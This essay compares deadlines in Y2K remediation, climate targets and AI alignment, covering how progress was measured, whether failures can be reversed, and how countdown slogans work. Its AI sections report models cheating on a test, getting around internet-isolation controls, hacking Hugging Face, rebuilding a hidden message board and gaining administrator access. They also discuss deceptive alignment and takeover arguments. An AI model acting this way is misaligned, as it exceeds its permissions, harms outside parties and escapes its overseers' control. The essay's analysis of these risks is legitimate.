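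Some of this had an innocent explanation. Six parts of the Defense Department had classed all their systems as mission-critical, while three had classed fewer than 10%, so some of the lists were probably too long. GAO had also urged agencies to set priorities, and retired systems no longer needed repair.

Reclassification raised the reported share of systems that were ready by shortening the list. In May 1998, agencies reported that 2,914 of 7,336 systems were ready, or 40%, up from 35% in February. If the list had kept its February length of 7,850, the share would have been 37%, so roughly half of the quarter's gain came from the shorter list. Government Executive's *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998) likewise attributes much of the progress to reclassification.

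Counting systems instead of using percentages gives a rough test of whether the later surge was real. The number ready rose from about 1,600 in May 1997 to about 3,650 in August 1998, or about 136 a month. Over the next nine months it rose to about 5,780, or 237 a month. By this measure the surge was real, but the pace increased by only about three-quarters. It more than doubled in percentage terms because the list of systems had also become shorter.

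The shorter list also made the projected finish earlier. At 136 systems a month, agencies would have completed the August 1998 list in November 2000 and the final list of 6,175 in March 2000, which was still too late. Most of the systems that left the list were probably dealt with eventually, because OMB reported in December 1999 that agencies had also finished over 97% of their less important systems.

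Self-reporting was a separate weakness. *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (Ferris, 1997) reports that no agency told OMB it was behind schedule in the first round of figures. In March 1998, GAO warned that nobody was consistently checking agencies' reports and that OMB had not defined what an agency must do to complete each phase. Two agencies could therefore mean different things by "tested".

The worst known case involved Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The health department reported that 54 systems run by its outside contractors were ready at the end of 1998. An independent reviewer found serious problems, and GAO concluded that none of them was ready. The 54 systems made up less than 1% of all mission-critical systems, so the mistake barely affected the government's total, but it could have mattered a great deal to people waiting for Medicare to process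 their claims.

The share of ready systems was also a poor guide to whether a public service would work. A benefit payment might pass through a federal agency, a state government and a bank, and a fault at any of them could stop it. In June 1999, Horn counted 94% of systems as ready, but only two of 43 major public programmes were ready, according to Nextgov's *Agency Y2K Grades*. In December, 99.9% of systems and 30 of the 43 programmes were ready.

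### Measuring progress on alignment

Agencies did not know the full size of the job at first either. Between May and August 1997, the number of ready systems hardly changed, but their share of the total fell from 21% to 19% because agencies had added about 900 systems to the list. By November, OMB described the total as essentially unchanged. Alignment researchers do not yet have a similarly stable list of the work to be done.

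Alignment researchers can measure progress on a particular failure, as in the Anthropic study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. But nobody knows how many other failures there are or how hard they will be to correct, so an average of the ten results would not show how much of the alignment work is done.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, within four years. It promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July. To succeed, it would also have to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved. OpenAI therefore had a deadline and some way to judge the result, but no count of the work needed to get there.

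The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike said his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. These events are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but they reveal little about how hard the problem is or whether a well-supported team would have met the target. The four-year period set for the work ends in July 2027. In November 2026, OpenAI said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

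The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, also has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

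The index grades what companies do and disclose, such as how they assess risks and whether they protect whistleblowers. Horn's first report card similarly rewarded agencies for having plans. A company with a good plan may still find that its method fails on the next model, much as the Agency for International Development found the date fault in its new computers. Even straight As would not show how many years of research remain. A bad grade is more informative, because a company without a credible plan is unlikely to succeed by accident.

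Anthropic's risk ratings, by contrast, measure the danger from a particular model in the ways people will use it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work to be very low but not negligible. In April it rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview's system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model, described it as both the best-aligned model the company had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

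A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it does misbehave and people trust it with more important work. If a model misbehaves half as often as the previous one but does four times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic's rating can also improve for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as closer monitoring. The rating helps a developer decide whether to release a model today, but a series of "very low" ratings would not show that the research is on course to be ready for much stronger models. Anthropic is also rating its own products, and GAO found the same weakness in the agencies' reports.

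### An invented example with nine cases

Without a count of the remaining work, a forecaster can still work out what different guesses would imply. For example, alignment might need another 3, 7 or 12 years of work, and the capability deadline might be 2, 4 or 8 years away. These numbers are invented. The table shows the nine cases they produce, assuming that the three values in each set are equally likely and that the time needed is independent of the time left.

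| Work needed | 2 years left | 4 years left | 8 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year late | 1 year early | 5 years early |
| 7 years | 5 years late | 3 years late | 1 year early |
| 12 years | 10 years late | 8 years late | 4 years late |

The work finishes before the deadline in three of the nine cases, a chance of one in three. If governments or developers push the deadline back by two years while alignment research carries on as before, the deadline is 4, 6 or 10 years away and the work finishes in time in four cases. Only the case that was one year late changes, because the others were late by three years or more. Cutting two years from the work would have the same effect.

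If the delay also slows alignment research by two years, the work needs 5, 9 or 14 years, and the chance of finishing in time returns to three in nine. This could happen if researchers needed the more capable models that developers had stopped building, which was Amodei's objection to an early pause. A delay improves the chance only to the extent that useful research continues during it.

The assumption that the time needed and the time available are independent matters just as much. Rapid progress in AI might shorten both, if AI systems do some of the alignment research. In the extreme case, the 3-year job always comes with the 2-year deadline, the 7-year job with the 4-year deadline and the 12-year job with the 8-year deadline. The work is then always late, even though the individual guesses are the same.

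The odds also change as time passes. If the deadline has not arrived after two years, the first column drops out, and the work finishes first in three of the remaining six cases. If the work is still unfinished after more than three years, the top row drops out too, and the work is on time in only one of the remaining four cases.

A reliable measure of progress would be very useful at this point. After three years of steady work, a 7-year job would be 43% complete and a 12-year job 25% complete. Researchers who could tell which job they had would know whether they had an even chance of finishing in time or, on these numbers, no chance unless someone moved the deadline or found a faster way to do the work.

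## What happens when the date passes

The consequences of being late are very different in the three cases. An agency that had not repaired a system by 1 January 2000 could still repair it on 2 January. If warming passes 1.5°C, the world can still stop it before 1.6°C. But if the strongest version of the race framing is right, developers who are late with alignment never get another attempt.

### Y2K failures before and after midnight

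Y2K had many deadlines, because programs that handled future dates could fail years before 2000. A system that issued three-year security passes could fail from January 1997, while one that handled dates only four days ahead would run until the last week of 1999.

Thomas repeats a story that the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock control system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900, making the meat seem nearly 90 years out of date. In 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". An insurer later sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Visa found that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily.

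In the last days of December 1999, card terminals across Britain rejected valid cards because the terminals checked dates four working days ahead, into 2000. Retailers said they lost $5 million in sales. According to GAO, the fault affected about 5% of the terminals that banks supplied and was largely over by the morning of 30 December.

The table gives some of the failures that came in 2000 and how long people took to put them right.

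| Failure | Began | Put right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US satellite intelligence system could not process data | Midnight GMT, 1 January | 3 January | GAO |
| Wind-shear alerts stopped at eight US airports | Midnight GMT, 1 January | Between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes later | GAO |
| Tax payments from 68 banks did not reach the US Treasury | 3 January | The next day | GAO |
| A bank could not receive Medicare transactions electronically | 3 January | 6 January | GAO |
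| Software at over 7,000 merchants produced 470,000 duplicate card charges | After 1 January | Mostly by 26 January | GAO |
| Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility rejected the leap day | 29 February | About 10 hours later | GAO |
| Hospitals in England gave pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome results | January | Too late for some of the women | Thomas |

The satellites kept working, but a ground station could not process what they sent. Thomas attributes this to a botched Y2K repair and writes that the Pentagon lost all the data for two and a half hours. Backup procedures then covered its most urgent needs. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for wind-shear alerts, which warn of sudden changes in the wind near a runway, so even a two-hour failure could have mattered in severe weather.

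The Down's syndrome failure did the most lasting harm. Laboratory software used by nine hospitals had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated women's dates of birth. The risk of Down's syndrome depends on the mother's age, so the results were wrong for more than 150 women. Some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests, and they lost the chance to decide with the right information. The software did not crash, and the fault went undetected until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

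Smaller errors continued for weeks. GAO found that by mid-February, 872 organisations had sent in at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly because they had not upgraded their systems.

Some repairs also had an expiry date. On 1 January 2020, a program repaired by windowing to cover 1920 to 2019 would read "20" as 1920, so the original fault would return twenty years later. Some personal computers had a window that ends in 2079, so anyone still using one in 2080 will have the same problem.

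### Why the failures did not spread

Many people had feared a cascade, with each failed system bringing down others. Thomas gives several reasons why this did not happen. The largest companies, which were in the middle of the main supply chains, had prioritised repairing their own systems and the connections between them. Systems also depended on one another less than people had thought, so there was often another way to get something done. Organisations that started late benefited from corrections suppliers had already made for everyone else.

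It also helped that 1 January 2000 was a Saturday. Agencies and banks spent the weekend testing their systems and could correct many faults before customers needed the systems. Staff at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, tested the system that tracks nuclear material and found that one part was writing four-digit years while another expected two-digit years. They moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected the fault.

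Organisations that missed the deadline could often work by hand. Guam ran food stamps, Medicaid and several other programmes manually because their replacement systems were not ready. A power station in Kazakhstan also ran one of its processes by hand, although each unit had 250 devices to control.

Haste caused some of the worst trouble. Thomas describes an Australian utility that installed a replacement system badly and could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

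The list of failures is incomplete. John Koskinen, who chaired the president's Y2K council, said on 3 January that some private companies were probably having glitches and not reporting them. Still, a company would have found it hard to hide a failure that cut off power or closed a bank. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reasonably treats the known failures as very few compared with the number of computers in use.

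### Warming past 1.5°C

Governments chose 1.5°C as a limit, and nothing in the climate changes suddenly when warming reaches it. Heat waves get longer, droughts destroy crops more often and glaciers melt faster with each fraction of a degree. In *What Does '12 Years to Act on Climate Change' Really Mean?* (Inside Climate News, 2019), the climate scientist Daniel Swain says no scientist claims that a "magical threshold" decides whether the planet stays habitable. Less warming is always better than more, so cutting emissions is worthwhile both before and after warming reaches 1.5°C.

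At the current rate, each extra year of warming adds a little under 0.03°C, so the harm from a short delay is fairly small and easy to estimate. Missing the limit by a year is still bad, but far less so than missing it by thirty.

Some losses do not follow this pattern because nobody can reverse them. A tipping point is a level of change beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. Inside Climate News cites studies finding that parts of the Greenland ice sheet are unlikely to recover, and that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may be at or very near a tipping point. Swain therefore thinks the 2030 deadline may have been too lenient in some respects, because it could suggest that everything is safe until then. Critics are right that 1.5°C is not a cliff edge, but there may be smaller edges above and below it, and scientists do not know exactly where.

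The world has not yet passed the 1.5°C limit. The limit refers to long-term warming, so one year above it does not count. Adding a year of warming at the current rate to the 2025 estimate by Forster's team gives about 1.4°C for 2026.

The United Nations Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable, and assumes that people will later remove enough CO2 to bring the temperature back down. Even if they do, a collapsed ice sheet will not grow back when the temperature falls. A world at 1.5°C in 2100 could have lost much more if it had spent fifty years above that temperature.

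### One critical try

The argument that AI allows no second attempt appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote in 2022. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI can kill everyone on Earth.
2. Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.
3. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weaker systems, where people survive the mistakes, and then rely on the same methods when the systems are dangerous.
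4. Some problems will appear for the first time in the dangerous systems, or return there after a patch that had seemed to work.
5. Alignment therefore has to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

Yudkowsky's main example of the fourth step is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds hard, because they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

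He thinks that having only one try and having limited time would each be a grave problem even without the other. He expects people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. A pause to buy time gives researchers longer to prepare for the critical try, but they still get only one.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) restates the argument with examples from engineering (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to help the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more corrections. Developers can retrain an AI model or switch it off, but a failure might disable these remedies too. One reader objects that more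 careful checking on Earth could have caught the Viking error. That is true, but Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the engineers were already being careful.

Another reader points out that each stronger generation of systems has its own critical try, so developers have to keep reducing the risk as systems become more capable. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, independent of the others. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the total chance stays below 10% no matter how many generations follow.

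### The reply that failures will come early

Several researchers have answered that developers will see plenty of failures before any critical try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post quotes three of them. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment through trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith says developers might learn from catching an AI that attempts to take over.

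An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and makes a similar case based on how organisations adopt new tools. It argues that companies do not put a system in charge of important decisions until it has worked in less important jobs, where a dangerous tendency would show. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with a factory. The essay treats deception as a serious engineering problem, but argues that developers have an advantage over the system because they can examine its internals.

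One of the essay's own examples shows how much this argument depends on the tests. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own early test, but in hospitals, where lives were at stake, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor does after suspecting sepsis. The failure was not harmless, but it was instructive in the way the essay predicts, because people found the fault and could stop using the tool.

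The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach researchers a great deal, and several commenters on his post accept that there will be a first critical try. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn will still apply to a system capable enough to be dangerous. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open.

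### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and doing so did not improve their scores.

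Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Over a thousand agents took part, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems like this one. The organisation calls the incident the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a person.

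People who expect early and instructive failures can point to how the incident ended. The models were far from able to kill everyone. The two companies found the intrusion, stopped it and investigated. OpenAI then delayed some training, isolated its test environments more strictly and spent more on monitoring. It described the incident as a "warning shot", and its staff learned that they had underestimated several kinds of misbehaviour.

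Those who fear that alignment allows only one critical try can point to how the attack began. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public. Employees had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Their other repairs happened to remove the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days. The small early failure did not prevent the larger one. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A more capable system with that kind of access might interfere with the tools that developers need to correct it, much as the Viking update did by accident.

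Neither reading settles the argument. The agents were trying to get a test answer, not power, so the incident is only indirect evidence about systems that might plan to take over. It is better evidence about the people involved, because the warning was available for weeks before anyone with enough authority understood it.

### When an early failure helps

The table compares the three problems, with a separate row for each side of the AI dispute.

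| Problem | Is the harm sudden? | Can people reverse it? | Do early failures give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Sudden in each system, but spread over years | Usually within days, with exceptions such as the Down's syndrome results | Yes, because later systems had the same kind of fault |
| Passing 1.5°C | Mostly gradual | The temperature perhaps, but not lost ice sheets | Yes for heat and drought, less so for tipping points |
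| AI, if there is one critical try | Possibly very sudden | No | Only if the lessons apply to much stronger systems |
| AI, if failures come early | Gradual, with some shocks | Mostly | Yes, if developers notice and respond |

One of the early date failures that Thomas lists shows that a warning is useful when it leaves enough time to act. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminium plant shut down because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, damaging equipment and delaying production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure just in time to override the system by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

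Climate warnings partly meet those conditions. A heat wave at 1.4°C is a good guide to heat waves at 1.5°C, and people have years to prepare. But an ice sheet may show no clear sign that it has passed a tipping point until the loss is already under way. Each new AI model differs from the last, and developers may have only months between them. Yudkowsky expects the differences to matter most when the systems first become dangerous. His critics think the differences will usually be small enough for lessons from earlier models to still apply.

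The answer also changes what it means to miss the deadline. The invented example with nine cases treated work finished one year late the same as work finished ten years late. That is right if a single failure ends everything. But if failures come early and people can recover from most of them, finishing one year late is much better than finishing ten years late, just as stopping warming at 1.6°C is better than stopping it at 2°C.

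## What "years left" messages do

In October 2018, newspapers reported that the world had twelve years to prevent a climate catastrophe. This became the best-known warning about 1.5°C of warming, and it gave many people the impression that disaster begins at that point, although the IPCC did not treat it that way. Critics call this kind of message deadline-ism because it presents climate change as having a fixed date after which action is too late. They expect it to backfire, while its defenders think it helped get people to act. Public figures now give similar countdowns for AI.

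### From a UN report to a slogan

The IPCC's special report gave a range of dates for reaching 1.5°C and, separately, estimated how far emissions had to fall by 2030. In *Communications*, a chapter on how the IPCC presents its work, Pearce and Lindemer trace the "12 years" slogan to a Guardian article whose writer read two statements in the report as a warning that the world had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". Dengler's *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years*, in Discover magazine, gave the full range of 2030 to 2052, but its headline used only the early end. According to the *2018 Year End Retrospective* (2018) from MeCCO, a project that tracks climate news in 62 newspaper sources, climate coverage worldwide peaked that October, mainly because of the IPCC report.

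The message became more extreme as it spread. In early 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would "end in 12 years" if nobody addressed climate change. The climate scientist Scott Denning told Inside Climate News that scientists work out a path for emissions that avoids very bad outcomes, somebody summarises it as halving emissions in about a decade, and somebody else shortens that to "12 years left". Denning saw some truth in the phrase, but thought it made people imagine living normally for eleven more years until the world ended.

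Activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion took up the slogan, as did the World Economic Forum and the United Nations Environment Programme. Politicians kept the end date and subtracted the years that had passed. Senator Bernie Sanders said "less than 11 years" in August 2019, and the American climate envoy John Kerry said nine in February 2021.

Pearce and Lindemer found that the IPCC never issued an official clarification. Correcting the slogan was awkward for individual scientists too. Allen (2019), an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the special report, explained in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* that whenever scientists criticise an environmental slogan, people who dismiss the whole problem seize on their words. But staying silent was also risky, because opponents of climate policy could use the slogan itself to caricature the concern,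 as the climate scientist Michael Mann told Inside Climate News.

### Deadlines that had already passed

"12 years" was not the first climate countdown. The table gives three others, all from essays by the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme.

| Who set it | When | What they said | When it ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair, UK prime minister | October 2006 | The world had 10 to 15 years to take the steps needed to avoid catastrophic tipping points | 2016 to 2021 |
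| Andrew Simms, New Economics Foundation | August 2008 | In 100 months the world could reach a tipping point for runaway climate change | 1 December 2016 |
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general | September 2018 | Without a change of course by 2020, the world risked losing its chance to avoid runaway climate change | 2020 |

Simms and his colleagues launched an online clock that counted down the 100 months by the second. A few days after it stopped, Hulme (2016) wrote in *Deadline-ism* that the world had certainly not passed a tipping point that week, and that nobody could know when such a threshold is reached. The second claim is easier to defend, but if it is true, Hulme could not have been certain of the first.

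*Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?* (Hulme, 2019) describes a long history of climate deadlines passing "with the threat unrealised". That is not quite a fair test of Blair, Simms and Guterres, who warned that later damage might become unavoidable, not that disaster would strike on the day. Some of the ice sheets may already be past saving. If so, Blair was partly right, but nobody could have seen it happen in 2016 or 2021. A warning that nobody can check is still a poor one, because listeners can't tell whether it is sound. Simms himself came to think that campaigners needed "a better story to tell".

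### What the critics object to

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, including Hulme and Pearce, make the fullest case against the slogan in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They argue that the countdown suggests a cliff edge in 2030, beyond which civilisation collapses, whereas most climate damage is likely to be gradual and intermittent.

Allen reached the same conclusion by considering two possible meanings of the slogan. It might mean that something terrible will happen in twelve years. Allen thought warming was more likely to reach 1.5°C around 2040. Even if that happened by 2030, he wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most people. Or the slogan might mean that the world has twelve years in which to act. Allen objected that this made waiting sound acceptable, when the IPCC's scenarios required cuts to begin at once.

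The blog Tax Research UK replied that Allen should have considered tipping points, which could make some damage sudden and permanent. Tipping points are a good reason for urgency, but they do not justify the 2030 deadline, because nobody knows whether one would come before 2030 or long after it.

The critics also expect the slogan to damage trust in climate science. Allen pointed out that the teenagers on strike in 2019 would be taxpayers in 2030, when the world would probably look much as it had before, and asked, "what will they think then?" A similar question came up in early 2025. January had been 1.75°C warmer than before industrialisation, and Grist, in an article about two climate studies, recalled the "12 years" headlines and asked whether the world was now at the edge of disaster. One month is weak evidence of long-term warming, but people who thought disaster would begin at 1.5°C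 might have expected to see it by then.

This loss of trust is still a prediction. The 100-month clock is slight evidence against it, because that countdown ended in 2016 and the next big one attracted far more attention only two years later. A failed deadline may do little harm to the next one if most of the audience never heard of the failed one. The "12 years" slogan is much better known, so 2030 will be a stricter test of the prediction.

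A third danger is that governments extend the deadline instead of meeting it. Asayama and colleagues draw on research into scarcity, which finds that people who are short of something concentrate on it but also tend to borrow too much. Governments short of time could borrow it by redefining the carbon budget to allow overshoot, so that a missed date no longer counts as a failure. They could also use solar geoengineering, which would hold the temperature down by reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth but wouldn't remove any CO2. People would later have to take the CO2 out of the air or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely.

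Officials now talk much more about overshoot, as the critics expected. But emissions have stayed near their record level, so governments would have had to discuss missing 1.5°C even if nobody had campaigned with a countdown.

Asayama and colleagues also fear that focusing on a single number crowds out other aims. Governments may choose policies that "hit the numbers" and ignore whether they are fair. Asayama later gave the example of a poor country that wants to extract its fossil fuels to pay for development. Its reserves may be among the least efficient to use, so keeping to a strict budget could mean leaving them in the ground, even though richer countries have emitted far more. He contrasts this tunnel vision with a "focus dividend", the extra attention that scarcity brings to an urgent problem.

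One of his own examples suggests that the tunnel vision is avoidable. The Green New Deal, which Ocasio-Cortez championed, grew partly out of the urgency the slogan created, yet it covered health care, affordable housing and jobs as well as emissions. Its supporters used the deadline to argue for broader changes, although they did not have to carry out the plan within twelve years.

The last criticism is that if there is no time left, leaders may claim there is no time for democracy. An essay from the Bennett School (2021) cites Hulme's warning that declaring a climate emergency can invite coercion, poor deliberation and the suspension of normal government. Hulme thinks fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly led many Americans to accept the invasion of Iraq. Asayama and colleagues add that others can use the language of emergency for purposes the campaigners never intended.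 The debate on solar geoengineering shows signs of this. Hulme quotes a director of a Harvard research project who called geoengineering "terrifying" but said the same of climate change.

Emergency declarations have mostly been milder than this. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, but the motion gave ministers no new powers. This is somewhat reassuring, but Hulme could answer that the danger is what a frightened public might accept later.

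Allen would replace the countdown with a bill. At around £200 to remove a tonne of CO2 from the air, each year of emissions at 40 billion tonnes leaves today's teenagers with a cleanup bill of about £8 trillion. The average European was emitting about seven tonnes of fossil CO2 a year, so a parent emitting that much would need to put £1,400 a year into a trust fund to cover the cost. The bill grows for as long as people delay, but it has no sudden threshold and gives nobody a reason to give up after a missed date.

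### The case for naming a date

Much of what climate campaigners wanted did happen after October 2018. School strikes spread around the world, Extinction Rebellion blocked streets, and parliaments and cities declared emergencies. In June 2019, the UK made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target, and many other governments made similar pledges over the next few years. *Twelve years to climate disaster?*, a University of Oxford podcast episode whose guests included Allen, credits the "twelve years" reporting with bringing the IPCC's findings to public attention.

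In *COP26*, an open letter, Allen (2021) told school strikers that they seemed to have achieved more in a couple of years than he had in three decades. He was praising the strikers rather than their slogan, but the movement might have been smaller if it had kept to his careful wording.

It is hard to tell how much the slogan contributed. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published its report, and Guterres gave his own warning in September, so the movement was already growing when the slogan appeared. Most of the net-zero pledges also used the report's other date, 2050. Drew Shindell, one of the report's lead authors, told Inside Climate News that the middle of the century was the more significant target, but that the world could not reach it at a reasonable cost without a good start in the 2020s.

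His remark points to a better defence of deadlines, which is that people can plan with them. Halving emissions in twelve years takes a cut of about 5.6% a year. A government that does nothing for the first six years then needs to cut almost 11% a year. With a date, the public can see long before the deadline how much harder waiting makes the task. Campaigners at the UN climate talks in December 2018 used the slogan to argue against waiting. *12 Years Left*, a piece in their newsletter ECO, told governments that they "cannot start in 2029".

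An article on the website Resilience, written early in the COVID pandemic, argues that deadlines focus people's efforts and translate temperatures and budgets into time, which everyone understands. It proposes a deadline of 19 November 2020, the last day of a UN climate conference at which governments were due to strengthen their promises. The pandemic then delayed the conference by a year. The conference date was a more useful kind of deadline than 2030, because it set a date for particular governments to take a specific action and involved no claim about the end of the world. The article adds that missing the date would not make it too late, a caveat that answers much of the critics' case but is hard to fit into a slogan.

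### What experiments have found

Some of the dispute is about how people react to a message, which researchers can test, but few have tested deadlines directly. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes the main exception, a 2021 experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse. They randomly divided more than 1,000 members of an online panel into three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action, another read a version that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the third read nothing.

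People who read the deadline article saw climate change as more severe than people who read nothing did, and they supported political action more. They were also more confident that they could do something about the problem, alone and together. The researchers found no sign of the despair that critics had predicted. People who read the refutation also became more confident, but their support for political action was not significantly higher than that of the group that read nothing.

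This is decent evidence against the idea that a deadline makes people give up at once, but weaker evidence that a deadline works better than other messages. The comparison group read no article, so part of the effect may have come from thinking about climate change for a few minutes. Two articles can also have nearly the same effect even if one is statistically significant and the other narrowly misses. The university reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The experiment also could not show what these readers will think of climate scientists in 2031.

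*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a much larger study, tested 11 other ways of making people care, all proposed by experts, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs by 2.3%. None of the approaches increased the effort people made in a task to get trees planted, and several reduced it.

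These results fit the history of the slogan quite well. A frightening message can spread widely without much change in what people are prepared to do. The effects were also largely limited to people who already accepted climate change. This supports another complaint by Asayama and colleagues, that deadlines mostly reach people who are already worried and may alienate the rest.

Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021), in *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, studied 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. People who thought climate change was urgent also tended to support general plans such as long-term emissions targets. According to Scimex's summary, *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, this support did not extend to policies that required sacrifices, such as eating less meat or using fewer petrol cars. Explaining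 what a particular policy was for seemed to help more.

Campaigners have found larger effects in their own tests. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports on messages shown to people in 23 countries. A message that combined urgency with protecting future generations raised strong support for government action by an average of 11 percentage points compared with no message, and one about making polluters pay raised it by 7 points. The first message appealed to responsibility as well as urgency, so the result does not show that urgency caused the increase. "Government climate action" is also easier to support than a tax or a ban.

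Together, the experiments provide little evidence that "years left" messages cause immediate despair, as critics fear, or that alarm alone will get costly policies passed, as defenders might expect.

### Alarm before the year 2000

Y2K shows that alarm can prompt action when the people who hear it know how to respond. In early 2000, a column in Communications of the ACM argued that serious social disruption could have occurred if extensive media hype had not stimulated significant progress in the previous six months. Martyn Thomas thinks some exaggeration was necessary to get people's attention. Both judgements come from computer specialists who had followed the work closely, but neither measured the effect, and Thomas had also sold Y2K services.

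The late progress probably happened mostly outside the US federal government. Its agencies had finished about 94% of their mission-critical systems by June 1999, so the hype of the following months could not have sped up much of their work. Smaller companies and other countries had started later, so they had more left to do.

The same column describes problems caused by the rush. Many attempted repairs introduced new errors, and people paid little attention to the risk that outsiders could use the repair work to steal software or plant hidden flaws. A preventive measure disabled one of the Pentagon's websites. Toronto abandoned its bus timetable system rather than repair it. The alarm also did not reach everyone who needed it. Some banks charged customers for the same purchase every day until the banks installed a correction that had been available all along.

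An alarmed manager in 1999 could order an inventory, hire programmers and test the result, while an alarmed voter can do much less about climate change and has to persuade others to share the cost. This may be why the Y2K warnings seem to have led to repairs while the climate experiments mostly show changes in opinion. Y2K managers also could not postpone their deadline of 1 January 2000.

### Countdowns for AI

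In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act on AI. The warning has the same ambiguity that Allen found in "12 years". Hinton meant the time left to act, but a listener could easily hear it as the time left before disaster. A year is too short for anyone to take the warning as permission to wait a decade. "Maybe" usefully signals that the estimate is uncertain, but it is probably the first word a headline would drop.

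The objection about a false cliff edge depends on the harm being gradual. Hulme contrasts climate deadlines, in which people imagine the Earth heading for a cliff, with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a comet is heading for the Earth. A countdown to a comet strike is accurate because all the damage comes at once and astronomers can calculate when. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment allows only one critical try, the harm from dangerous AI would also arrive suddenly. Warning of a cliff edge would then be justified, but naming the year would not, because nobody can calculate it. If most AI failures instead come early and people can recover from them, the criticism of the climate slogan applies to AI almost unchanged.

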